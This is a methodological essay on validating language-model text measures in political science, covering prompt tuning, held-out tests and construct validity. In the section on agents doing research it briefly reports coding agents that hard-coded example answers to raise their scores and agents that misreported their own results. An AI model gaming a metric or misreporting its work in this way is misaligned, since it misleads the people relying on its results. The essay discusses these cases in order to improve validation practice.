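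The political scientist Amy Catalinac worked this way when she studied how a 1994 electoral reform changed what Japanese candidates talked about. She fitted a topic model to 7,497 candidate manifestos, read the words and documents in each topic, and, with her hypotheses in mind, refitted the model until the topics made sense. Then she checked the topics against well-known facts about Japanese politics. A strict critic would object that her hypotheses shaped the measure she used to test them. Her defenders can answer that nobody could have listed the themes of Japanese campaigns without reading the manifestos.

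Grimmer, Roberts and Stewart guard against overfitting. In the book's chapter on *Coding a Training Set*, they advise researchers to write a short first codebook and have coders try it on some documents. The researcher then revises the codebook to fix ambiguities and missing categories until the coders notice no serious problems. The coders apply the final version to separate documents, which supply the data for the analysis. This is close to the strict rule about fresh data. A strict critic thinks the earlier rounds use up evidence, but Grimmer and colleagues see them as the stage where the researcher learns what she is measuring.

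The political scientists Fariss and Jones (2017) argue in *Enhancing Validity in Observational Settings When Replication is Not Possible* that tuning can add evidence of predictive validity. For studies of events that nobody can rerun, they propose that researchers estimate how badly a model would predict new cases and then adjust it to reduce that error. They argue that this adds evidence because it lowers the risk of overfitting. Comparing models in this way can also expose underfitting, when a model misses real regularities. The argument is sound for prediction if the final error estimate comes from data that did not guide the adjustment. It does not establish whether a model that predicts a criterion better also measures the construct better.

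### Working out what counts as hostile

A poor validation result sometimes reveals a fault in the definition. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, allow for this in a five-stage procedure for classifying political texts with language models. The researcher first writes a codebook with a definition, clarifications and examples for each category, then runs tests that need no labels to see whether the model follows instructions consistently. Next, she hand-codes a small sample, measures the model's accuracy and studies its errors. If the results are poor, she may revise the codebook or change the model. If neither helps, she can train the model further on human-coded examples.

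Halterman and Keith tried the procedure on records of protests in the United States, records of political violence in Pakistan, and party manifestos. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card had trouble following the codebooks, and further training improved their performance by up to 55%. Because the procedure involves repeated revision, Halterman and Keith reserved 15% of each collection as a test set and did not use it anywhere in the paper.

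In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) explained why definitions deserve this much work by comparing four codebooks that researchers use to identify protests. The codebooks differ on whether a protest needs a minimum number of participants (one requires at least three), whether labour strikes count, and whether an event still counts if the protesters are violent. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore has different correct labels in different projects, and no codebook is more accurate than the others.

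Human coders used to ask researchers such questions, which forced them to settle the answers. A language model given only the word "protest" returns plausible labels without prompting the researcher to define it. Halterman and Keith simulated the consequences for a researcher with a theory about peaceful protests only. In their artificial data, peaceful protests had a small positive effect on an outcome and violent ones had a strong negative effect. One codebook excluded violent events, and the other did not mention violence. In each of 250 runs, they generated 10,000 model labels and 1,000 expert labels, then applied Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates were right on average, and a more accurate model only made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates were wrong no matter how accurate the model was,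 because the experts had followed the same faulty definition.

This is a strong reason to revise. If the researcher with the manifestos discovers that her definition of hostility does not cover border security, leaving the prompt unchanged would keep a known fault. But the simulation also shows a limit of tuning against labels. Her model could reach 100% agreement with the experts without her finding out that their codebook omits something important.

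Halterman and Keith suggest two other tests of a codebook. It should settle every question that specialists consider relevant, and two experts working separately, using only the codebook, should agree almost perfectly. The researcher can revise her definition against these tests as often as she likes without looking at the expert survey, which then remains available as a check.

A model may not follow even a good codebook. He, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) found that clearer codebooks substantially improved classification, yet models could still fail when the researchers changed the names of the labels, the order of the categories, or which definition belonged to which label. If a researcher swaps the definitions of "riot" and "demonstration" and the model keeps using both words in their everyday senses, its earlier accuracy came mostly from what it already associated with the words rather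 than from the definitions.

### The criterion as target and as evidence

Whether tuning against a criterion does harm depends on how the researcher uses the criterion. She may treat it as a target to reproduce for texts where it is missing, or she may cite her scores' agreement with it as evidence that they capture the construct.

In supervised learning, the criterion is a target. People label some of the documents, and the researcher trains a model to give the rest the labels that those people would have given. Grimmer and Stewart (2013) add that a classifier's performance varies between contexts, so researchers have to check its accuracy each time. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) extends the idea to prompting. It uses the Global Populism Database, a collection of political leaders' speeches with human ratings of how populist they are. The researchers turned the training materials for the database's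 human coders into a prompt and tested how well various language models reproduced the ratings.

The researcher with the manifestos uses the expert survey differently. She wants to measure hostility, not predict how political scientists fill in questionnaires. The survey is useful to her because the experts and her model reach their scores by different routes, so if they agree, hostility itself is a good explanation. Agreement between two thermometers that work on different principles is convincing for the same reason. If somebody has adjusted one thermometer to match the other, their agreement is no longer much evidence of the temperature.

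Published studies often leave it unclear which role the labels play. In *Toward a framework for creating trustworthy measures with supervised machine learning*, Park and Montgomery (2025) found 14 articles from 2020 to 2023 in two leading political science journals that measured a concept in this way. Thirteen reported some check on the model, usually its fit to the labels within the training sample. Only four assessed the quality of the labels, and nine did not validate the final measure. They recommend dividing the labelled documents into one large group for training and three smaller groups for checking the labels, the fitted model and the final scores. The check on the model shows whether it matches the labels, so evidence about the construct has to come from the checks on the labels and the scores.

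### Text scores and survey answers from the same organisations

*Reproducibility is not construct validity*, a 2026 study by Veronika Batzdorfer and Carlo Santagiustina, collected 857 public submissions about European AI regulation that companies, public authorities, campaign groups and others sent to the European Commission in 2020 and 2021. For 348 of these, the study had an unusually direct criterion, because the same stakeholder had also rated from 0 to 5 in a survey its concern for safety, its concern for rights, and the importance of explainability, meaning that people can find out why an AI system reached its decision.

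Batzdorfer and Santagiustina used the language model Qwen3.5 to score every submission five times on the same three subjects. Agreement among the five runs was above 0.99, but the scores were only weakly related to the survey answers.

| Subject | Correlation of text scores with survey answers | Gap between the averages, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | 1.05 |
| Rights | 0.18 | 0.98 |
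| Explainability | 0.10 | 1.18 |

Even the highest correlation is poor evidence that the model measured concern about rights in particular, because the rights scores correlated almost as well with survey answers on explainability (0.16).

Part of the explanation is the wording, since the prompt was about mentions of safety risks and the survey question was about how worried the respondent was. Nearly every stakeholder who raises safety in a submission is concerned about it, so mentions are a poor measure of how concerned they are. The submissions were also public. Relative to other stakeholders, business associations expressed about one standard deviation more concern in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities expressed about 0.7 standard deviations less. The gap also tended to be similar in neighbouring countries, though that result is sensitive to a correction for multiple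 tests.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not conclude that the survey is right and the texts are wrong. Survey answers are biased too, partly because respondents want to look responsible. The text scores are not a substitute for survey answers about how concerned organisations are, but they may still help researchers study how organisations talk about AI risk in public.

After seeing the low correlations, they wrote a second prompt that told the model to predict each stakeholder's survey answers, explained each point on the scale and included worked examples. The correlations then ranged from 0.05 to 0.16. They call this a marginal improvement, but the highest correlation fell slightly, and with 348 cases each figure has a standard error of about 0.05. They infer that the problem is deeper than prompt engineering. One revision with one model is weak evidence for that, although it is hard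 to see how any prompt could recover a private rating that the public text does not reflect.

They deliberately went no further, arguing that repeatedly refining the prompt against the survey answers would make agreement with the survey part of what they were optimising. Their appendix is somewhat at odds with this. They wrote the second prompt because the first had failed against the survey, and they report taking its examples from the validation sample, the same 348 cases. That amounts to a round of tuning, even if they never used the correlation to choose between prompts. This does little to weaken their conclusion, because tuning tends to make a result look better and this one stayed poor.

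### What a fresh sample restores

Suppose the second prompt had worked, and after a few more rounds the correlation reached 0.80 and stayed there on hundreds of new submissions. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina recommend a strictly separate test set to anyone who tunes, but they deny that passing such a test establishes validity. They say it shows that "benchmark alignment generalizes across observations". The model's output matches the survey answers and will probably keep matching them in new cases from the same setting. If those answers partly reflect the wording of the questions or a wish to look responsible, a model tuned to match them can reproduce these influences too, which will raise its correlation on the test set.

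A correlation of 0.80 shows only that the scores agree with the survey, whether or not the measure was tuned. But tuning makes an invalid measure more likely to reach that agreement, so the correlation is weaker evidence of validity. The earlier calculation, in which a single pass multiplied the odds of validity by 16, assumed that nobody had tuned the measure to pass.

Now suppose the researcher tunes on a large development sample, and tuning an invalid approach has a 50% chance of finding a real but irrelevant regularity that predicts the criterion. The regularity also holds in new cases, so the invalid measure has at least a 50% chance of passing the held-out test. Even if a valid measure is certain to pass, a pass can then multiply the odds that the measure is valid by at most 1/0.5, or 2. Adding held-out cases with the same criterion does not raise this limit.

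How much evidence is lost depends on how thoroughly the tuning searched. A researcher who has clarified one ambiguous sentence in her prompt is unlikely to have stumbled on a pattern that predicts the labels without reflecting the construct, so her result on fresh data keeps most of its value. A program that trains on thousands of labels will use any pattern that predicts them. A fresh sample therefore gives an unbiased estimate of how well the measure agrees with the criterion, but it restores only part of the evidence about the construct.

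### Learning the party instead of the policy

In the manifestos, the most likely irrelevant regularity is party family. Suppose 8 of the 40 parties belong to the nationalist right. On the 0-to-10 immigration scale, the experts place these 8 at 8.5 on average and the other 32 at 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. After much tuning, the researcher has a prompt that makes the model only identify the 8 nationalist parties, perhaps from their mentions of sovereignty, and give them all one high score and every other party one low score.

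Those scores would correlate with the survey at about 0.73. The correlation would be about as high in either half of a random split, on average across cross-validation folds, and in other countries with similar party systems. But the scores could not distinguish a liberal party from a conservative one, and they would not change if a social democratic party adopted a much harsher asylum policy.

Di Cocco and Monechi (2021), in *How Populist are Parties?*, did something similar with a measure of populism, using manifestos from six European countries. They labelled every sentence in a manifesto as populist if experts had listed the party as populist. They trained classifiers on 70% of the sentences and scored each manifesto by the share of its remaining sentences that the classifiers labelled populist. The classifiers generally did well on the held-out sentences, and the parties' scores correlated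 strongly with other expert surveys.

Two other political scientists then examined what the classifiers had learned. In Germany, the two most informative words came from the names of the two parties on the list. In Spain, four of the top five were Catalan, because the only Catalan manifestos in the data came from a listed party. The critics also shuffled the manifestos at random among the parties and retrained the classifiers, 500 times for each country. The scores still correlated with an expert survey at 0.69 on average, although they no longer reflected what the parties had written.

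If Di Cocco and Monechi had kept whole parties out of the training data, they would probably have exposed the reliance on party names. That split would not have caught a classifier that relied on vocabulary shared by a whole party family. The other expert surveys were also a weak check, because they agreed so closely with the list that a classifier that reproduced the list was almost bound to agree with them.

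### When matching the criterion is enough

The defense of tuning is strong when researchers accept a criterion as the definition of what they want to measure, because the measure then only needs to reproduce that criterion on new cases. Halterman and Keith limit their argument to tasks in which every document has a correct label once the codebook is complete. For such tasks, the party-family problem is an ordinary classification error, which a representative test set will reveal. Any remaining doubt about whether the labels capture "real" protest is a doubt about the codebook. Similarly, a model that reproduces the ratings in the Global Populism Database is about as valid as those ratings, at least for similar speeches.

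The researcher could take this route by calling her scores "predicted expert placements". She could then tune the prompt freely, test it once on parties she had set aside, and use it to score parties that the Chapel Hill survey does not cover. The test would directly support the claim that her scores predict expert placements.

But the claim holds only for parties and elections like those in the test. A rule that worked there may fail if she uses the prompt for the 1990s, when parties wrote about immigration in other terms, or for a period when mainstream parties were changing course. She would also have to keep calling the scores "predicted expert placements". If she concludes from them that centre-right parties have grown more hostile to immigration, she is making a different claim, which the held-out correlation across all parties does not support.

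### Checks that the tuning has not touched

A researcher who does claim to measure hostility needs a test that her tuning could not have prepared the model to pass. She could use a criterion that played no part in the tuning, such as how a party's members later voted on asylum bills, but it has to separate hostility from party family. Nationalist parties usually vote for restrictions, so scores that only distinguished those parties from others would still predict the votes fairly well across all parties.

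Looking within party families is more revealing. Among the 32 parties outside the nationalist right, the scores in the example are identical, so they cannot correlate with anything. A real measure of hostility, with random errors just large enough to lower its overall correlation to the same 0.73, would still correlate with the experts' placements at about 0.59 among those 32 parties (95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.78). She can therefore distinguish the two measures without new data, even though they would perform equally well on every random split. Changes over time provide a similar test. A party's family rarely changes between elections, so if a party's scores rise when the experts move it towards a tougher policy, the model must be responding to something other than party family.

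Discriminant checks are useful but imprecise with so few parties. In the earlier example, a sound measure should correlate with the experts' EU placements at about 0.42, but with 40 parties the observed correlation could fall anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.65 by chance. The check would therefore detect a measure that strongly reflects nationalism but miss one that reflects it more mildly. She also has to avoid revising the prompt until the check passes, because the EU placements would then become development data as well.

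A language model may also have memorised the criterion, if its developers trained it on the survey or on articles that discuss its results. Halterman and Keith considered this for their three collections and judged them mostly safe, meaning that the data were probably not in the models' training text. It would be hard to say the same of the Chapel Hill survey, which is public and used by many political scientists.

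She can test for it by giving the model only a party's name and the year and asking for a score. Suppose these name-only scores correlate with the survey at 0.80, the manifesto scores correlate with it at 0.81, and the two sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.95. With the name-only scores held constant, the correlation between the manifesto scores and the survey falls to about 0.27, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 40 parties. If the two sets correlated at only 0.85, it would be about 0.41, and the manifestos would be adding information. Neither result is conclusive, because a model may have learned from other sources that a party is hostile and also detect the hostility in its manifesto.

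A more direct test is to attach one party's name to another party's manifesto and see whether the score follows the name or the text. Removing the names altogether, as Corti and Siraj plan to do, is weaker on its own, since a model may recognise a party from its slogans or the names of its leaders. A survey wave that appeared after the model's training ended helps less than it seems to, because most parties stay close to their earlier positions and only the few that moved are informative.

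## How far results move with a text model's settings

The more a researcher's results change with the model's settings, the more she can gain by tuning. If every sensible prompt gave nearly the same scores, she would have little to choose between, and the strict rule about fresh data would burden her more than it helped. Some experiments measure optimism, the gap between a result on the data used for tuning and the result on new data. Others measure how often a later finding, such as a difference between two parties, appears or disappears when the settings change. Findings can be unstable in this way without any tuning, so instability alone is not evidence of optimism.

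### Preprocessing and ready-made dictionaries

Results varied with researchers' settings before language models existed. Researchers who count words must first decide whether to drop punctuation, numbers and very common words, and whether to reduce words to their stems. In 2018 the political scientists Matthew Denny and Arthur Spirling considered seven such yes-or-no choices, which give 128 versions of any collection of texts. They showed that the estimated order of British party manifestos depended on the version. In 2021 Chung-hong Chan and colleagues used ready-made word lists to calculate 37 sentiment scores for one large body of news, and related each score to approval of the US president. Only some of the relationships were statistically significant. Chan and colleagues advised researchers not to test one hypothesis with several word lists.

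Both studies are about unstable conclusions. Neither chose a version by its fit to a criterion and then tested it on new texts, so neither shows how much that choice would have overstated the fit.

Researchers can also choose which validation check to use. *Validation in unsupervised Computational Text Analysis Methods* (Bernhard-Harrer, 2024) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Different validation methods favoured different settings, and the settings led to different interpretations of the same texts. Which of two kinds of topic model ranked higher also depended on the check. If a researcher keeps whichever model passes her check, her findings therefore depend partly on which check she chose.

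### Thirteen million labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often labels from a language model lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. Their 37 labelling tasks came from 21 published datasets and included the stance of tweets, the topics of survey answers and the economic ideology of British manifestos. Eighteen models, from very small ones to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

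They then divided each set of texts into two groups in many ways, for example Conservative against Labour manifestos, or texts that contain a certain word against texts that do not. For each division they asked whether a label was significantly more common in one group, which gave 2,361 hypotheses. They tested every hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the human one.

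The strongest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses for which the human labels showed a difference and those for which they did not. Drawing conclusions at random would give a rate of 62.5%, weighted the same way.

The 31% applies to a researcher who picks one reasonable prompt and accepts the result. Baumann and colleagues also calculated how often at least one combination of model and prompt gave a particular wrong answer, which is how often a researcher who wanted that answer could get it by trying every combination.

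| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o, average over prompts | At least one combination among all 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that the human labels do not show | 26% | 94.4% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 98.1% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 68.3% |

The rates in the first column are already worrying, because a sound test should find a nonexistent difference only 5% of the time. These false differences appear because a model's mistakes are rarely spread evenly. For example, a model that tends to label any speech about borders as hostile will create a false difference in hostility between speeches that mention borders and speeches that do not.

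The second column includes some very weak models, which a careful researcher would not use. With only the seven best models, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false difference for 69.7% of the null hypotheses (those for which the human labels showed no difference). Seven models with five prompts each make 35 combinations, with an average false-positive rate of about 27%. If their errors were independent, at least one false positive would be almost certain for each hypothesis. Four independent tries would give roughly the observed 69.7%. This comparison is rough because some hypotheses are easier to get wrong than others, but it suggests that good models share many of their mistakes.

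The second column also assumes that the researcher chooses settings because they give the result she hoped for. If she instead tunes a prompt to agree with human labels and tests her hypothesis only afterwards, her risk of a wrong conclusion is closer to that in the first column. She may still overstate how well her prompt agrees with the labels, and Baumann and colleagues did not measure that.

Baumann and colleagues can count a model as wrong even when its result is almost the same as the human one, for example when the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04. False positives were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the rate approached 70%. But errors remained frequent far from the threshold, and the overall estimates changed little when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human results. Even when model labels led to the right conclusion, the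 estimated size of the difference was off by at least 40% on average.

### How much depends on the prompt

Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion. The task accounted for 21% of the variation that the regression explained, and label accuracy accounted for 8%. Whether the prompt included worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief together accounted for about 0.1%. The regression explained only 15% of the total variation, so prompting's measured share of the total is even smaller.

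A researcher may still gain a good deal by trying many prompts. The regression holds accuracy constant, so it leaves out the main benefit of a better prompt, which is more accurate labels. It also compares types of prompt rather than individual wordings, and Baumann and colleagues found that paraphrases of the same prompt sometimes differed widely in accuracy.

In one analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models judged whether 141 answers from AI systems were safe, each using five prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. But another 12.4% came from prompts affecting the judges differently. A wording that makes one model stricter may make another more lenient, and a researcher who tunes a prompt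 for a single model can exploit that difference.

The estimate also depends on which prompts the researcher includes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompting accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the output limit cut off many answers. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. If it had been included and the cut-off answers counted as wrong, the share due to prompting would have risen to 70%. For the researcher with the manifestos, how far tuning can move her correlation depends on how much her versions differ. Rewording one sentence may barely change it, while a new model or a new way of handling manifestos that don't address an issue could change it a lot.

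### Choosing a model by its score on labelled texts

In their later experiments, Baumann and colleagues compared ways a hypothetical researcher could use between 25 and 1,000 human labels. One was to try all 18 models on the labelled texts and keep the most accurate. This lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, which was the model selected in 49% of cases.

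Selecting on labelled data therefore did some good, as it should when the candidates really differ in quality. The published comparison covers only the later conclusions, not how far the winner's score on the labelled texts overstated its accuracy on the rest. Baumann and colleagues had human labels for every text, so their data could be used to measure this.

With 100 human-coded texts and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when the researcher used the model's labels for all the texts or for all those that humans had not coded. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a language model.

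Corrections such as design-based supervised learning, which adjust the model's labels by the errors found in a human-coded sample, also reduced false positives. One variant reached the intended 5% rate with 100 labels. But the corrected tests missed more real differences than tests on the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. This is compatible with the proof that the corrected intervals are valid in large samples, because a valid interval can still be too wide to detect a real difference. With few labels, the correction sometimes failed to run until Baumann and colleagues changed its settings.

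One set of labels had a weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 93% but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Even a 93% score on data not used for tuning would therefore not show that a finding based on the labels is reliable.

### Agreement with the criterion itself

A text model's agreement with human data can vary with its settings as much as a later conclusion does. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) studied "silicon samples", in which a language model answers a questionnaire in place of people. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, the randomness or reasoning effort of its answers, the amount of demographic information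 in the prompt, and whether the model saw the questions together or one at a time.

Among the real people, the two scales correlated at 0.26. Among the simulated ones, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, with an average of 0.21. With 85 simulated people per version, sampling error alone would spread the correlations from about −0.10 to 0.48, so the settings must account for much of the range. Small changes to the settings had large effects. For example, the most accurate version gave a correlation of 0.24, but raising its temperature (which controls how random the answers are) from 1 to 1.5 changed it to −0.18.

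Cummins then checked how much better than chance the best versions were. He repeatedly split the real people into two halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulated samples, so a typical simulation did about as well as a small sample of real people. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one simulation had a smaller error than the human half, but on average only 45% of the simulations did. A researcher who reported only the best simulation could claim that it outperformed human data, and readers could not tell that a typical version did not.

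The most successful version overall beat the human half in 89% of splits, but its prompt contained no demographic information. It could hardly have been simulating those particular people, so its success is weak evidence for the method. Versions that ranked people more accurately on the first scale also tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales.

In a second study, Cummins reran Lisa Argyle and colleagues' well-known simulation of survey answers in 66 ways. The correlation between the patterns of association in the human and simulated answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. This range shows how much the choice of version can change the result, but it does not measure optimism, because Cummins did not select the best version and test it against new respondents, and some versions may really be better than others.

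### Error that more data do not remove

Sampling error shrinks as the number of documents grows, but differences between prompts and judges do not. Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Three language models acted as judges, using five prompts to score pairs of answers that visitors had voted on. A 95% interval calculated from a single judge and prompt was reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons per model. With 2,000, it contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

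Whether this counts as error depends on the claim. If the researcher claims only that one frozen prompt agrees with the experts, that prompt's lasting advantage is part of its true quality. If she claims that language models in general can measure hostility from manifestos, she is generalising over prompts and models as well as parties, so an interval based only on the number of parties is too narrow. In Messing's analyses of safety and political ideology, simple standard errors of this kind were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

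The same lasting differences let a developer gain from selection even in a large dataset. Messing calculated how many rating points a developer could expect to gain by entering 27 equally good versions of a model and publishing the one that scored highest. With 3,464 votes per model, the expected gain was about 10 points when people voted, 41 points when one language model judged with one prompt, and 7 points when the score was an average over three judges and five prompts. Averaging also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. A researcher with several defensible prompts can likewise average their scores instead of picking one, but this helps only if she decides which prompts to average before she sees how well each one does.

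### Programs that write their own prompts

Studies of automatic prompt optimisers, such as those by Lumer and colleagues and by Mitra and Mahmud, measure optimism most directly.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models improve their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, sorting customers' messages to a bank, and solving grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set that was reused in every round. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 examples that the program never used.

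In preregistered runs, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. This gap followed a similar pattern over time in every condition, rising in the first few rounds. Two widely used optimisers also overstated their gains with 16 validation examples, GEPA by 26 points and MIPROv2 by 7.

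The size of the inflation depends heavily on how similar the errors of reworded prompts are, and Hu and Tang's data help to estimate this. They report how often one rewrite of an instruction got an example right and another got it wrong. If each rewrite is right about 70% of the time, their figures imply that the errors correlate at somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on the task and model. A correlation of 0.9, which makes tuning look fairly harmless, is at the favourable end of this range.

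After the first round of rewriting, only 4% to 39% of new instructions were better than the ones they would have replaced. More cautious rules for accepting a change, such as choosing on one half of the selection set and confirming on the other, did not produce better final instructions than keeping the highest-scoring one. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 examples that had played no part in the selection removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly advises social scientists to use separate stages for exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it.

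Smaller studies of other tasks mostly found similar results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes three attempts to tune prompts for checking AI-written clinical notes. In two of them, gains of 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations disappeared on 47 others. In *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026), language models sorted the organisations and hobbies mentioned in interviews with displaced Karelians. Two stronger models wrote 20 new prompts after seeing errors on 20 items, and only 7 of the prompts did better than the original on the other 30. The paper concludes that people had already made the instructions clear enough, though a real gain of a few points would be hard to detect with 30 items.

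*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared how candidate prompts ranked during the search with how they ranked on new cases. Across 34 combinations of model and benchmark, the median rank correlation was 0.20. The chosen prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on new cases, so the search score was somewhat informative. The comparison covered mainly the highest-scoring candidates, and their narrow range of quality lowers the correlation.

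A gap between validation and test scores can have causes other than selection bias. *GAAPO* (2025) compared methods for tuning hate-speech prompts and attributed differences of up to 0.3 between the two scores to selection bias. But one method scored 0.34 on validation data and 0.52 on test data. Selection bias inflates validation scores, so a higher test score points to another cause, such as an easier test set.

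The clearest counterexample is *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), in which an automatic loop refined prompts on 150 hospital discharge summaries. The results were nearly the same on 150 held-out summaries and only slightly lower on samples of 1,000 and 5,000. But they measured agreement between different prompts, not agreement with a correct answer, so they are evidence that the prompts were reliable on new notes.

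The table shows the size of each overstatement and the number of cases used for tuning. The largest overstatements came from runs with only 16 cases, though the rows are not strictly comparable because some overstatements are of the final score and others are of the gain over the first prompt.

| What the program tuned | Cases used for tuning | Overstatement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that Qwen models wrote for themselves | 16 | 13 to 20 |
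| The same | 256 | 1 to 5 |
| Prompts for law, mathematics and other tasks | 14 to 32 | 2.7 on average |
| Models for five classification tasks | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0 to 1.9 |

The third row comes from Mitra and Mahmud, and its modest average includes large differences. One of their prompts for recognising hearsay gained 20 points on 25 validation examples but only 2 on the test, where it corrected seven answers and turned six correct ones wrong.

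### Agents that do the research

The last row comes from Bertran and colleagues, whose AI agents wrote and trained whole models rather than writing prompts. In these runs, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. That limit does not explain the small gaps between validation and held-out scores, because the gaps were also small when the agents saw full scores. Having thousands of validation cases probably helped keep them small.

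Validation scores are less reliable when agents have less data or judge their own progress. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with agents in old Kaggle competitions, in which choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting to the reused validation data and to agents reporting misleading scores for their own work. The figure probably overstates the effect of these problems, because choosing by test score also favors entries that were lucky on the test.

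In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to analyse recordings of Quran recitation, and some stored the answers to the examples in the program. One paragraph telling the agents about a held-out test stopped this and removed a large score gap that had made one agent seem better. The paper warns that a loop that reports a single score will favour whichever agent is more willing to exploit it.

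### Faults that a held-out score does not reveal

Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, used such a loop to build a text measure of whether cognitive scientists treat Bayesian models as descriptions of what the brain does or merely as useful mathematical tools. One expert scored 251 quotations from 15 articles. An AI agent used 151 of them to revise the prompt, and the other 100 were split evenly between a development set and a held-out set. The agent made more than fifty attempts over twelve versions of the prompt.

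The main result of Kucuk and colleagues was a combined index of agreement, with a maximum of 1, among the scores from three language models and the expert's codes. The final prompt scored 0.791 on the quotations used for tuning, 0.812 on the development set and 0.763 on the held-out set. The drop is small, and with 50 quotations it could easily be chance. Kucuk and colleagues also scored earlier versions of the prompt on the held-out set, so it was not quite untouched.

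One of those earlier versions had done better, at 0.807 on the held-out quotations. But with that version, the models had put 99% of their scores at the midpoint of one of the scale's seven bands. They agreed because they were ignoring the finer distinctions the codebook asked for. Kucuk and colleagues then required each new prompt to keep using the whole scale, even if that lowered agreement somewhat.

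Some prompts also gave away part of the answer by including a default band and the rough frequency expected for each band. Removing these hints lowered the score by about 0.04, nearly as much as the drop from the development set to the held-out set. A held-out test would probably not have exposed the hints, because the same expert had coded the held-out quotations and the hints were just as useful there.

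## Preregistering the expected correlations

The stance measure of Kucuk and colleagues kept a high agreement score even though the models' ratings left most of the scale unused, because a model can score well on a single metric without measuring stance properly. Researchers who validate questionnaires have long asked for more than one number. Before anyone sees the results, they write down how a sound measure should relate to several criteria, including some it should be unrelated to.

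### From one correlation to a network

The idea goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which describes a hypothetical test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also agree with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students and with an established anxiety scale, but have little to do with social class or career aims. In the example, the first two correlations are 0.45 and 0.68 and the others are negligible, so ambition is an unlikely explanation.

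Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of expected relations a nomological network, and they hold that a construct gets its meaning from its network. On this view, a researcher who cannot say what hostility to immigration should and should not correlate with has not yet defined it.

They also say that successful predictions support a measure more when the criteria are very different than when the criteria are similar. A correlation can be too high. If an item on an intelligence test correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, they would suspect that it measured little besides age. A researcher who changes a test's scoring after a failed prediction needs new data to validate the new scoring, just as she would if she changed the theory instead.

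In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two constructs by at least two methods and correlates all the measures with one another. *Quantifying Construct Validity* (Westen and Rosenthal, 2003) gives a small example with depression and dependency, each measured by a questionnaire and by observers. The depression questionnaire correlates at 0.50 with observed depression, at 0.30 with the dependency questionnaire and at 0.10 with observed dependency. The 0.30 partly reflects the shared method, since some people describe themselves gloomily on any questionnaire.

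The researcher with the manifestos could do the same by also having her language model score each party's opposition to the European Union. The model's immigration scores should correlate more strongly with the experts' immigration placements than with its own EU scores. If they correlate more strongly with the EU scores, the model is probably scoring each party on one general impression.

COSMIN, an international set of standards for choosing health questionnaires, asks researchers for hypotheses about how strongly a questionnaire will correlate with others, and its checklist for study design has a separate part on testing them (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2019). *A systematic review of tools designed for teacher proxy-report* applies the usual generic ranges: at least 0.50 with measures of similar constructs, 0.30 to 0.50 with related but different ones, and below 0.30 with unrelated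 ones. A questionnaire gets a positive rating if at least 75% of the results agree with the hypotheses, as *Measuring carer quality of life in Duchenne muscular dystrophy* explains.

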